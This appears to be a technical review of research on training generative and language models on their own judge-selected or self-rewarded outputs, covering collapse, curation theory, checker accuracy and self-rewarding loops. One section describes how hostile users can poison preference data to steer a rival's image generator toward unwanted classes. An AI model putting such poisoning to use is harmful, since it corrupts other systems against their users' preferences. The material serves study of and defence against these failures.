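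In their preprint, Jangjoo and colleagues are also more cautious than the coverage. They write that the benefit of outside data depends on the model and the source of the data. Regularisation, which pulls a model's parameters towards values chosen in advance, can also prevent collapse in some cases, but it didn't in their version of the count model. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) mentions similar evidence from restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, and says tests on larger models are still to come.

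### Why the answers differ

Much of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it to mean error that grows without limit, Dohmatob and colleagues to mean error that more data can't remove, and Jangjoo and colleagues to mean the loss of nearly all variety. The linear model with accumulating data avoids collapse in the first sense, because its error stays below 1.64 times the starting level. But no amount of synthetic data brings its error below the starting level.

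The results also depend on what kind of mistakes the models make. In Gerstgrasser's regression, the mistakes come from random noise and partly cancel out across generations. Dohmatob's synthetic data are wrong in the same direction however many examples there are, so the mistakes don't cancel out. Language models probably make both kinds of mistake, because finite samples add noise and settings that favour likely words push every generation towards common phrasing. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that one such setting made error rise faster when new data replaced old.

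The studies also differ in their supply of real data. Gerstgrasser's loops keep one original collection, which makes up a shrinking share of the total. Fu and colleagues reuse the original data at a constant share. The Google study adds new real data in every round, which is why its error can eventually reach zero. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows that, in a network of models, one trained only on synthetic data may still avoid collapse if the model supplying that data has a stable source.

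So no single percentage of real data is safe for every loop. Many of the theorems also describe infinitely many generations. Actual training involves a limited number of generations and a fixed amount of real data, as *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) points out. For a developer planning five generations, the speed of the decline may matter more than where it ends.

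In the main experiments and theorems, each model also trains on its predecessor's output without any scoring, whereas developers usually score and select such data first. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left filtering by people to future work, and Dohmatob and colleagues noted in 2024 that filtering still lacked rigorous study. A judge might remove the errors that otherwise build up, as developers hope when they train a code model on code that the model itself has reviewed. It might also discard rare content faster than chance would. A judge would also give the drift a direction. Unscored loops that start with 60% definitions and 40% examples can end with either, but a judge that prefers examples would push all of them towards examples.

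## What does choosing by score do over many generations?

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) works out what eventually happens when each model trains only on judge-selected outputs of the previous model.

Midjourney, an image generator, offers four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB consists of pictures that users picked this way. A model trained on it learns from users' preferences, although the dataset includes no scores or rejected pictures.

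### Why repeated selection is repeated reweighting

In Ferbach's model, the current generator produces K candidates and a curator picks one. The curator picks candidate x, which has score r(x), with probability exp(r(x)) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all K candidates. It therefore tends to pick higher-scoring candidates but sometimes picks a lower-scoring one. With two candidates, this is the formula that reward models use.

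The winners form the next training set. If the next model copies their distribution perfectly, its probability of producing x is

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) × average of [ K · exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + S) ]

where S is the sum of exp(r) over the other K − 1 candidates. When K is large, the denominator comes close to K times Mₜ, the average of exp(r) over everything the current model produces. The two Ks cancel, which leaves

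pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · exp(r(x)) / Mₜ

This has the same form as the one-step rule for score conditioning, with exp(r(x)) in place of P(high | x). Each further generation multiplies by exp(r(x)) again and rescales, so after t generations

pₜ(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(t · r(x))

If one output scores one point higher than another, its frequency relative to the other's grows by a factor of 2.7 in one generation, 20 in three and 148 in five.

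Reinforcement learning from human feedback leads to a similar formula. It usually looks for the model π that maximises

average score − β · D(π‖p₀)

where D measures how far π has moved from the starting model p₀. The solution is proportional to p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β). Comparing the two formulas gives β = 1/t, so ten generations of selection have the same effect as one round of reinforcement learning with a penalty of only 0.1 for leaving the starting model. The developer never sets this penalty, and it weakens with every generation.

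Explicit penalties can weaken in the same way. For instance, Kimi K2's training penalised moves away from the previous version of the model. If each round penalises distance from the latest model with weight β, t rounds together act like a single round with weight β/t, so the penalty limits each step but not the total distance. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of repeated update for language models with checkable answers, and *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) notes the same accumulation in image generators.

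A small K slows the process because an output can become at most K times as common in one generation. Always taking the top-scored candidate favors high scores more strongly than Ferbach's rule does. If the curator takes the best of four each time, a second-generation winner is in effect the best of 16 original outputs, and a fifth-generation winner is the best of 1,024.

Ferbach and colleagues also prove how fast the scores rise. If r* is the highest score the starting model can reach, the average of exp(r) grows in each generation by at least

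((K − 1)/K) · Var(exp(r)) / exp(r*)

where Var is the variance across the current model's outputs. For very large K, the growth is exactly the variance divided by the current average. Selection therefore works quickly while scores differ widely and slows as they become alike. In the long run, the average reaches its maximum, exp(r*), and the variance vanishes.

If the starting model gives the top-scored outputs some probability, the loop converges to those outputs alone. They keep their original proportions, so if two kinds of picture tie for the top score and one was three times as common as the other at the start, it stays three times as common. The model stops changing only when all its outputs get the same score.

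### What happens when the judge is partly wrong?

Suppose a model gives three types of answer to a question. Type A is sound, type B is polished but weaker, and type C is poor. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The judge labels them "high" with probability 0.6, 0.8 and 0.2, so it correctly ranks A above C but wrongly ranks B above A. Each generation trains only on answers labelled "high", which multiplies each type's share by its probability of getting the label.

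| Generation | A | B | C | Judge's mean | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 47% | 21% | 32% | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 55% | 33% | 12% | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 54% | 42% | 4% | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 48% | 51% | 1% | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 41% | 58% | under 1% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Limit | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Choosing by score works well for the first three generations. Type C falls from 60% to 4%, and quality nearly doubles. But the ratio of B to A grows by a third in every generation, since 0.8/0.6 is 1.33. This does little harm while both are replacing C. Once C has almost gone, B can grow only at A's expense, and quality falls. By generation 10, the judge's mean score is 0.77 and true quality is 0.56.

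The judge's mean score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would see progress slow after generation 3 but no sign of a decline. B's small starting share only delays the result.

Now suppose half of each generation's training data comes from the original mix of answers and half from the latest model's "high" answers.

| Generation | A | B | C | Judge's mean | True quality |
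|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 39% | 16% | 46% | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 41% | 19% | 40% | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 41% | 21% | 38% | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 39% | 23% | 38% | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Limit | 37.5% | 25% | 37.5% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

This anchor removes the early peak in quality. Quality never rises much above 0.51, because the original mix keeps bringing back poor answers. Average quality is higher without the anchor in every generation after the start, although both loops end at 0.50. A developer who could measure quality independently would do better to drop the anchor and stop at generation 3.

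The anchor preserves variety and keeps the score usable. With it, type A still makes up over a third of the answers, so a better judge could later pick it out. Without the anchor, A falls below 1% by generation 20. The anchor also keeps the judge's mean score close to true quality.

The exact match at 0.50 depends on the numbers in the example. If only a fifth of the data came from the original mix, B would settle at 62%, and the judge's mean score would be 0.66, while true quality would be 0.52.

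A developer can also apply the judge to the anchor. In *Aligning One-Step Generative Models with Reward-Weighted Transport Distillation*, Wang, Cheng and Ying (2026) train image generators towards a mixture of the current model's output and the original model's output, each reweighted by score. In the three-answer example, an equal mixture would settle at 48% A, 33% B and 19% C. True quality would be 0.62 and the judge's mean score 0.59, so the loop would keep more of the early gain.

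Wang and colleagues used the method to raise one generator's GenEval score from 73 to 80. GenEval tests whether pictures contain the requested objects, and the training scores came from the same kind of test, though on different prompts. Wang and colleagues warn that their theory describes an idealised version of the method.

### How much does real data hold the loop in place?

Ferbach and colleagues prove two results for loops that mix selected outputs with a fixed source, such as real data. Let α be the share from the fixed source. The average of exp(r) then stays above its value in that source by at least

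α²(1 − α) · ((K − 1)/K) · Var(exp(r)) / exp(r*)

where the variance is that of the fixed source. This guarantee is largest when two-thirds of the data are real, but it can be far below the actual gain. In the three-answer example with half the data from the original mix, it promises a rise of less than 0.01 in the judge's mean, which actually rises by 0.12.

The second result limits how far the model can move. If α is greater than (K − 1)/K, no output can become more than

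1 / (1 − (K − 1)(1 − α)/α)

times as common as it was in the fixed source. With four candidates and 90% real data, the limit is 1.5. With 80% it is 4, and at 75% or below the theorem gives no limit.

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, show that above the same threshold the loop settles on a single distribution, whatever model it starts from. For an unlimited number of candidates, they also find a formula for the final distribution. Each output's share is its share in the fixed source multiplied by

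α / (1 − (1 − α) · Q(x)/c)

where Q(x) is the factor that selection applies to x and c is the long-run average of Q. For type B in the example, with α = 0.5, Q = 0.8 and c = 0.5, this gives 2.5, which takes B from 10% to 25%.

In this unlimited case, any anchor above zero is enough, provided that the top-scored outputs have some probability in the fixed source. The much higher figure for four candidates comes from a proof that 75% real data is sufficient, but that much may not be necessary. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether loops with less real data also settle.

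An anchor also makes the final result less sensitive to small errors in the scores. Without one, a tiny change in the scores can produce a completely different final distribution. If the judge labelled type A "high" with probability 0.79 instead of 0.6, the loop would still end with only B, but at 0.81 it would end with only A. This difference would take many generations to matter. With A at 0.79, B would need about 87 generations just to catch up. Over five generations, the size of the judge's errors matters much more than which type would eventually take over.

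With enough real data, Zhao and colleagues can bound how much changing the scores affects the model, however many generations the loop runs. For example, with four candidates and 90% real data, changing every score by up to 0.1 moves less than 2% of the model's probability from some outputs to others.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as planes, cats and ships. In each generation, an image generator made 50,000 pictures, and the selection rule kept 2,500 for training. The scores came from a separate classifier that was right about 92% of the time.

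When the score was the classifier's probability that the picture showed a plane, the generator was producing almost only planes within ten rounds. In another experiment, the score was the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the class, and was not meant to favour any class. But the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions grew steadily more unequal. If selection favours one class over another by only 5% per generation, the ratio between them doubles in about 14 generations.

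Precision, which measures how many generated pictures resemble real ones, rose in all the experiments, so the individual pictures did not necessarily get worse. A broader measure of how far the generated collection was from the real one worsened sharply, and Ferbach and colleagues attribute this mostly to the skewed class proportions. When two-thirds of each training set was real photographs, the classes stayed roughly equal in size, and the average confidence score rose and then levelled off.

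### What if the curators disagree?

People have different tastes, and the same person may choose differently on different days. Zhao and colleagues represent both by adding a random fluctuation to each candidate's score. With many candidates, the factor Q(x) is the average of exp(score) over these fluctuations. Without an anchor, the loop converges to the outputs with the highest Q.

This average favours outputs that divide opinion. Suppose half the curators score one picture 3 and the other half score it 0, while everyone scores a second picture 2. The first picture has the lower average score, 1.5, but it wins in the long run because its average of exp(score) is about 10.5, compared with 7.4 for the second.

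In Zhao's model, the fluctuations are independent, as if a different person scored each candidate. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, instead let one preference decide each whole choice. Preference 1 decides with probability q and preference 2 with probability 1 − q. For large K, selection multiplies the probability of x by

q · exp(r₁(x))/Z₁ + (1 − q) · exp(r₂(x))/Z₂

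where Z₁ and Z₂ are the current averages of exp(r₁) and exp(r₂). As the outputs that preference 1 favours become common, Z₁ rises, so each of them gets a smaller boost. This can stop either kind from taking over. For example, if one judge always picks explanations that open with an example and makes 70% of the choices, and the other always picks definitions, then 70% of every later generation will open with an example.

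Real preferences overlap, so one judge sometimes selects what the other prefers. Falahati and colleagues calculate that the final share of each kind lies between 37.5% and 62.5% if each judge makes half the choices and its factor for the other's favourites is at most a fifth of its factor for its own. With more overlap, the model may settle on a single compromise.

The theorem also assumes many candidates in each set. Suppose that one kind of output has fallen to a small share a, and only one judge ranks it first. If each set has K candidates, about K × a of the sets contain this kind. The judge decides a fraction q of those sets, so the next share is about q × K × a. The kind will disappear if qK is less than 1. With four candidates and a judge that makes a fifth of the choices, qK is 0.8, so the outputs that only this judge ranks first will disappear.

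Experiments by Falahati and colleagues support the main result, with one exception. They repeated the CIFAR-10 loop with preferences for different classes and measured class entropy, which is 0 when every picture shows the same class and 2.3 when all ten classes are equally common. Entropy was 0.03 with one preference, 1.10 with two equally weighted preferences, and 1.69 with five. But when two preferences made 30% and 70% of the choices, entropy was only 0.04. A stable 30/70 mixture would have given 0.61, so the less influential preference had almost no lasting effect. Small candidate sets may partly explain this.

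They also retrained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, for 30 rounds, each time on a selection from 500 of its outputs. Selecting only for helpfulness or only for safety made the model worse at the other. When each judge made half the choices, the model did reasonably well on both. Its outputs were also more varied, scoring about 0.60 on a measure of distinct word pairs, compared with 0.47 to 0.49 with a single judge.

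Curators can also act in sequence. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) describes a model's owner who selects the training data and a public that then chooses which of the model's outputs to share. If some outputs are favourites of both, only those survive. If there are none, what survives comes from the owner's favourites, and the public can only choose among those.

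In the theory, the owner's advantage depends on its choices training the model directly, while the public's choices enter a growing dataset. If both selections fully reweighted the model in each generation, their factors would multiply to exp(r_owner + r_public). The order of selection would then not matter, and an output that neither side liked best could win.

Falahati and colleagues also prove that, when the owner and the public disagree, no loop of this type can simultaneously keep outputs that only one side favours, give both sides equal influence and reach the same result from any starting model. A loop in which two judges take random turns, as in their later paper, can do the first two. Its result still depends on the starting model, because the outputs that each judge scores equally keep their original proportions.

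### Which assumptions matter most?

The theory assumes that the judge stays the same. If it changes, the scores from successive judges add up:

pₜ(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(r₀(x) + r₁(x) + … + rₜ₋₁(x))

Independent errors partly cancel in this sum. Over t generations, their total typically grows as √t, while the total effect of any real difference in quality that all the judges detect grows as t. The effect of an error that every judge shares also grows as t, so more generations don't make it relatively smaller. Replacing the judge therefore helps only if the new one makes different mistakes, which is less likely when the developer builds each judge from the model just trained. Some choices may also be hostile, but *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) finds that a loop can still converge to users' real preferences under certain conditions.

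The theory also assumes that each model perfectly matches the distribution of selected outputs, as if it were trained on unlimited samples. If one answer in a million scored two points more than all the others, in theory it would make up more than half the output after seven generations. In practice, a sample of 50,000 answers would probably not include it, so selection could not make it more common.

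Shu and colleagues show that further training on the same samples can't fix this. If a model answers a problem correctly with probability p, the developer needs about 1/p samples to find a correct answer. Drawing new samples from the improved model can help, but only if earlier rounds have made correct answers more common.

Reweighting also can't create a new kind of output, because an output with zero probability stays at zero however high its score. But language models generalise, so training on one good solution can make a related one more likely, even if it wasn't in the data. The theorem doesn't cover this effect, so it can't settle whether reinforcement learning with checkable answers gives models new abilities or makes them use existing ones more often. Shu and colleagues mention this dispute.

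The theorems by Ferbach and colleagues apply to a model that learns only from its own outputs and a fixed source. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that also train on each other's outputs. The paper proves that the pair stabilizes if both models use enough real data. Even then, giving one model more selected data can lower its own final score or the other model's.

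A weakness of their worked example of a model harming itself is that repeated training would not reach the equations' balance point, because some deviations from it grow by about 64% with each exchange between the models. Their simulation of two simple models gives better evidence for harm to the other model. Selecting more of the first model's data raised both models' scores when the two were weakly linked, but when the link was strong, it raised the first model's score and lowered the second's.

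## How accurate must the scores be?

A judge that makes mistakes can still improve the next model, because training combines many scored examples. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculated how many mistakes a simple case can tolerate. A generator sorts examples into two classes and mislabels a share p of them. A checker then keeps each correct label with probability φ and each wrong one with probability ψ. With unlimited data, a new model trained on the kept labels learns the right rule if more of them are correct than wrong, which means that (1 − p)φ must be greater than pψ. This sets a limit on the generator's error rate:

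p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

If the checker keeps 80% of the correct labels and 20% of the wrong ones, the generator can mislabel up to 80% of examples before the new model learns the opposite of the right rule. This limit is 50% without a checker and 100% with a perfect one.

Feng and colleagues tested this with a small neural network, the generator, that predicted the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices. It came within 1% of the right answer about 20% of the time. A new model trained on 10 million of its unchecked answers did worse than the generator. They then tried checkers that kept every accurate answer and a random share of the inaccurate ones. New models began to beat the generator when the limit in the formula reached about 0.65, where the checker discarded just under half of the inaccurate answers. A perfect checker nearly doubled accuracy.

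For a generator that is wrong 80% of the time, the two-class formula would have required a limit of 0.8. A likely reason for the difference is that wrong eigenvalues vary, so they are easier to outvote than the wrong labels in a two-class problem, which all agree.

A more capable model isn't always a better checker. In another experiment, Llama 2 7B learned to summarise news from an eighth of a large collection of articles, then summarised the whole collection. Training on the summaries to which Llama 2 itself assigned the highest probability produced a better model than the generator. Llama 3 wrote better summaries, but its selections were about as useful as a random sample. Some of the gain from self-selection may have come from articles the generator had not trained on. A developer can estimate ψ/φ before training from examples with known answers, and in these experiments the resulting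 limit was a good guide to which checker would work best.

### Why repeated rounds change the threshold

Feng's formula covers one round of training. For repeated reinforcement learning, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) find in *Rate or Fate?* that only the sign of φ − ψ determines whether wrong answers die out or take over. They take over if the checker accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. If it accepts right answers more often, wrong answers die out, and errors in the scores mainly slow the process.

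Suppose a model is right 10% of the time and the checker again accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If each new model reproduces the mixture of answers it was trained on, each round of selection multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by four, so the share of right answers rises to 31%, then 64%, then 88%. Feng's two-class model would have failed in the first round because it adopts whichever label is more common, and 69% of the accepted answers would still have been wrong.

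This works only if φ stays above ψ as the model changes. In the earlier three-answer example, φ stays at 60%, but ψ rises from 29% to 64% by generation 2, as polished but weaker answers replace the poor ones.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable checkers, similarly concludes that random errors mostly delay learning, while wrong answers that a model can find and repeat lead to a plateau or collapse. In the statistical model of retraining in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), a biased checker helps at first but eventually leads the retrained model away from the truth.

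### When a little outside data is enough

Selection can't supply right answers that the model never produces, so *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) adds an outside source of answers, such as human workers. In each round, the model answers every question several times and the checker keeps the correct answers. Questions the model never got right in that round go to the outside source, which needs to answer only a fixed share β of them correctly. The next model trains on the kept answers and on all the outside answers, including the wrong ones.

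Once a right answer enters the training data, the next model will sometimes produce it. The checker can then recognise it and add it again in later rounds, until it outweighs the wrong answers. If the outside answers have a suitably small weight in training, the number of rounds needed to bring the error rate down to ε is at most about

(ln(2/ε) + 2) / β + 1

With an outside source that is right 10% of the time, reaching 5% error takes up to 58 rounds. For 7,000 questions, the theorem also requires about 170 attempts per question in each round.

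The theorem allows poor outside answers but requires a perfect checker for the model's own answers. It also assumes that each model exactly reproduces the proportions in its training data, and that the outside source still answers a share β of questions correctly when only the hardest remain. The result shows that accurate scores can make up for inaccurate data, but it does not establish how well inaccurate scores would work.

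Amin and colleagues tried the method on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using school math problems with known answers. They used extra attempts by the original model as the outside source. Over five rounds, accuracy on new problems fell from 21.9% to 15.3% without a filter and rose to 37.1% with one. Adding outside answers raised it to 44.6%, or 43.8% when half of those answers were wrong. One round of training on human-written solutions gave only 36.9%. On programming problems, the filter also helped, but the outside answers made no clear difference on new problems.

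### When a model's confidence sets its reward

If no exact checker is available, a developer can reward agreement among the model's own answers. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied two such rewards. A majority-vote reward gives 1 to every attempt that matches the most common answer and 0 to the rest. A frequency reward scores each attempt by the share of all attempts that gave the same answer.

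The researchers define three measures of what goes wrong. Let r be the reward that an attempt receives, r* the reward an exact check would give it, and r̃ the reward based only on the model's own set of answers. Then

noise = average of |r − r*|

coupling = 1 − average of |r − r̃|

skew = (under-reward / over-reward) − a / (1 − a)

where a is the share of attempts that are right. Coupling is 1 when the model's own answers fully determine the reward. The last term in the skew is the ratio of under-reward to over-reward that would result if errors were equally likely for right and wrong attempts. A negative skew means that over-reward is more common than that.

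Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a question. Seven share one wrong answer, two are right and one has a different wrong answer.

| Answer | Attempts | Exact check | Majority vote | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared wrong answer | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Right answer | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Other wrong answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The majority vote gives the wrong reward to nine of the ten attempts, so its noise is 0.9. The noise of the frequency reward is (7 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.1)/10, or 0.66.

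The training method removes most of the frequency reward's large apparent advantage over the majority vote. Tan and colleagues used GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. After this adjustment, each attempt with the shared wrong answer gets +0.65 under either reward, while each right attempt gets −1.53 under the majority vote and −1.38 under frequency. Both rewards therefore train the model to avoid the right answer.

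As a result, the model may become more confident in its mistake. If nine of the next ten attempts give the shared wrong answer and one is right, noise rises to 1.0 for the majority vote and 0.9 for frequency. If the nine agreed on the right answer instead, noise would be 0 for the majority vote and 0.1 for frequency. Confidence therefore makes these rewards more accurate when the model is right and less accurate when it is wrong. Once all ten attempts agree, they get equal rewards, so the push is zero and the model learns nothing more from the question.

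Skew is easier to see across several questions. For the ten attempts alone, the skew under the majority vote is slightly positive (2/7 − 2/8, or 0.04), because most attempts are wrong and can only be over-rewarded. If the model also gets a second question right ten times out of ten, 12 of the 20 attempts are right, so evenly spread errors would cause 1.5 times as much under-reward as over-reward. The actual ratio is still 2/7, so the skew is about −1.2.

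To separate the effects of the three measures, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on 375,000 generated arithmetic problems. They started with exact rewards and added controlled errors. More noise slowed learning and lowered final accuracy, and enough noise made training collapse. At the same level of noise, over-reward did more harm than under-reward. Under-reward weakens the push towards right answers, whereas over-reward also pushes the model towards wrong ones. Stronger coupling helped when the majority answer was right and hurt when it was wrong.

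In another test, the researchers corrected some of the errors in the majority-vote reward during training. Without corrections, the model reached 57.6% accuracy. Removing all the under-reward raised accuracy to 74.8%, while removing only 30% of the over-reward raised it to 75.4%. Removing all the over-reward raised it to 96.0%. This comparison doesn't isolate the type of error as well as the controlled study does, because a majority vote may produce more over-reward than under-reward, as it does in the ten-attempt example.

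### Does an ensemble solve the problem?

To address this, Tan and colleagues let several models reward one another's attempts. In the main version, two copies of a model train on different questions, but the method pools their attempts to calculate the rewards. The reward is close to a majority vote when the pool agrees strongly, and closer to how often each answer appears when the pool is divided. When confidence is low, the method also trains on fewer attempts with the majority answer. Finally, the researchers merge the copies into one model.

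They tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six sets of competition mathematics problems:

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 25.7% |
| The model's own verdicts as a prompted judge | 13.4% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% |
| Best earlier self-rewarding method | 35.3% |
| Ensemble | 37.5% |
| Checked answers | 38.9% |

The ensemble scored 2.2 percentage points higher than the best earlier method (6.2% in relative terms) and 1.4 points lower than training on checked answers (3.6%). The gap with checked answers was much wider on the arithmetic problems, where the best ensemble reached 71.5% and training on checked answers reached 93.2%. Training with the ensemble also reduced the share of arithmetic problems on which at least one of 16 attempts was right, from 89.2% to 75.8%. Training on checked answers raised it to 95.5%.

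The two copies of the mathematics model started out identical, with the same weaknesses, so at first the pooled majority was only 0.5 percentage points more accurate than the average copy. The advantage grew to 4.9 points during training, then shrank to 2.1 by the end.

### Can a model review its own code?

*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) tested review over five generations with four code models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each round, the current model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000, and the model trained on them. One version had no review. Another kept only programs that compiled, meaning Python could parse them. For self-review, the model wrote 20,000 programs, scored each by how much more likely it found the label "good" than "bad", and kept the top quarter. The researchers also tried a fixed rule against short or repetitive programs, and another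 form of self-review that kept the programs the model found most probable.

No form of review stopped the decline. The figures below are single-attempt success rates on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems with automatic tests.

| Model | Start | No review, round 5 | Compile check, round 5 | Good/bad self-review, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder 1.1B | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
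| StarCoder2 3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 8.5% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama 7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 15.9% |

Self-review did best for three of the four models on this test. StarCoder2 and Code Llama got their highest final scores on another test, MBPP+, with no review. Some of these differences may be chance. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so the gap between 7.3% and 7.9% is one problem, and the follow-up robustness checks used one run per setting.

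Song and colleagues conclude that stable loops need outside verification, but their experiments support this only indirectly. Their filters check whether code compiles or looks repetitive, not whether it solves the problem, and no people reviewed the code. With Qwen2.5-Coder, about 90% of the programs accepted by the compile check in round 5 ran successfully, compared with 33% without review, but a program that runs can still give the wrong answer. When Amin and colleagues kept only programs that passed tests of their output, their model's success rate on new problems rose from 27.4% to 32.0% over five rounds.

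The training setup may also have caused part of the decline. Without review, three of the four models had more than 60% of their five-round loss in the first round, before errors could build up over several generations. In a separate test, the model kept 18% of its original score when 5% of its training data was fresh, verified examples, compared with 25% when it trained only on filtered output.

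Song and colleagues also prove that self-review has no effect if the model is equally likely to accept everything it tends to write.

### What if someone wants the scores to be wrong?

Hostile users can do more damage than the same number of random errors. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* considers a company that recruits people to give misleading preferences on a rival's image generator. In theory, the loop still moves towards what genuine users want if the hostile preferences correlate positively with theirs, but this is no longer guaranteed if the correlation is negative.

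The experiments used the CIFAR-10 photographs and assumed that users liked planes best, then cars, and so on through the ten classes. In each round, the generator made 50,000 pictures and trained on 25,000 selected ones. With honest preferences, it produced more and more planes. When an attack targeted 20% of the preference pairs, it ended up producing mostly the three least popular classes. Flipping the same share of preferences at random did less harm. Results varied between runs, but in the main example the generator still made a reasonable share of planes and cars.

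Altering a fifth of the preferences could have such a large effect because a reward model learned from them and then guided the selection, so the altered pairs could change the scores of pictures that no hostile user had seen.

The pictures showed no significant loss of quality. A clear picture of a horse passes a quality check even if users wanted a plane, so inspecting pictures one at a time would miss the attack. A developer would have to track how often each class appears and compare those rates with preferences from a source the attackers can't influence.

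Adding real photographs moved the generator's output back towards the mix of classes in the original collection, but not towards what users preferred. The photographs came from CIFAR-10, where all ten classes are equally common, so they contain no information about which classes people like. Removing unusual preferences isn't a safe solution either, because it could also discard the preferences of genuine users with minority tastes.

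## How far can a language model improve on its own scores?

Self-review did not stop the code models from getting worse, but Llama 2 70B seemed to improve when Yuan and colleagues trained it using its own grades. Their experiment introduced self-rewarding training. In each round, the model grades its own answers, and DPO trains it to favour the highest-graded answer to each prompt over the lowest-graded one.

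To teach the model to grade, the researchers included 1,630 examples of grading in its initial training, alongside the human-written answers. An early version of the model wrote the grades, and the researchers kept only those that matched people's rankings of the answers. The first of the three models, M1, had only this initial training, so the experiment includes only two rounds of learning from self-assigned grades.

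| Measure | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |
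| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.3% | 69.3% | 69.4% |

The win rate doubled on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's, but results on the four tests with known answers stayed level or fell. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the training prompts had little to do with the skills those four tests measure.

The model's judging improved too, but mostly before the loop began. Training on the grading examples raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, and the two self-graded rounds added three more points. The loop included no further grading examples, though Meta-Rewarding, a later variant, also trains the judge. Among answers that the model graded a perfect 5, the share that people had ranked best rose from 41.5% to 44.3%, then fell to 43.2%.

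The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and found that later models had a larger advantage over a baseline. This suggests that GPT-4's judgments at least partly reflected what people value, though the check was small and people may also prefer longer answers. The loop also had some outside help, since the researchers saved a copy of the model every 200 steps during DPO and used comparisons by Anthropic's Claude 2 to decide when to stop.

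Later studies, mostly with smaller models, found that the gains can level off after one or two rounds, as Yuan and colleagues expected, and that a decline can follow.

### When the model ranks its answers wrongly

Wang, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *CREAM* that the method doesn't guarantee that the model's rankings are right. DPO ignores the size of the gap between two grades, so it treats even a near-tie as certain, and the next model learns any mistakes in the rankings.

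Wang and colleagues worked mainly with small versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, which were poor at grading with written instructions. One round of rubric grading lowered Llama 3's average test result from 80.2% to 77.6%. Their main experiments therefore used a different score:

score(x) = log pₜ(x) − log p₀(x)

where pₜ is the current model's probability of writing answer x and p₀ is the original model's. An answer scores highly if training so far has made it more likely, so each round tends to repeat the preferences of earlier rounds.

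CREAM checks these scores against the previous model's. Both models rank the same five answers to a prompt, which gives ten pairs to compare. If the two rankings put eight of the ten pairs in the same order, their consistency is 0.8. The average over all prompts, C, then sets the weights in the training loss:

C · loss(best over worst) + (1 − C) · loss(worst over best)

With C at 0.8, training widens the gap between the two answers only until the model is 80% confident in its preference, whereas ordinary DPO would keep widening it.

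The researchers ran both methods on Llama 3 and measured average accuracy on five tests with known answers, covering science, common sense and mathematics. The training prompts included practice questions for the same tests, without the answers.

| Model | Self-graded rounds | Plain self-rewarding | CREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0 | 80.24% | 80.24% |
| M2 | 1 | 80.99% | 81.72% |
| M3 | 2 | 80.71% | 83.37% |
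| M4 | 3 | 79.32% | 83.65% |
| M5 | 4 | 75.55% | 83.08% |
| M6 | 5 | 68.59% | 82.73% |

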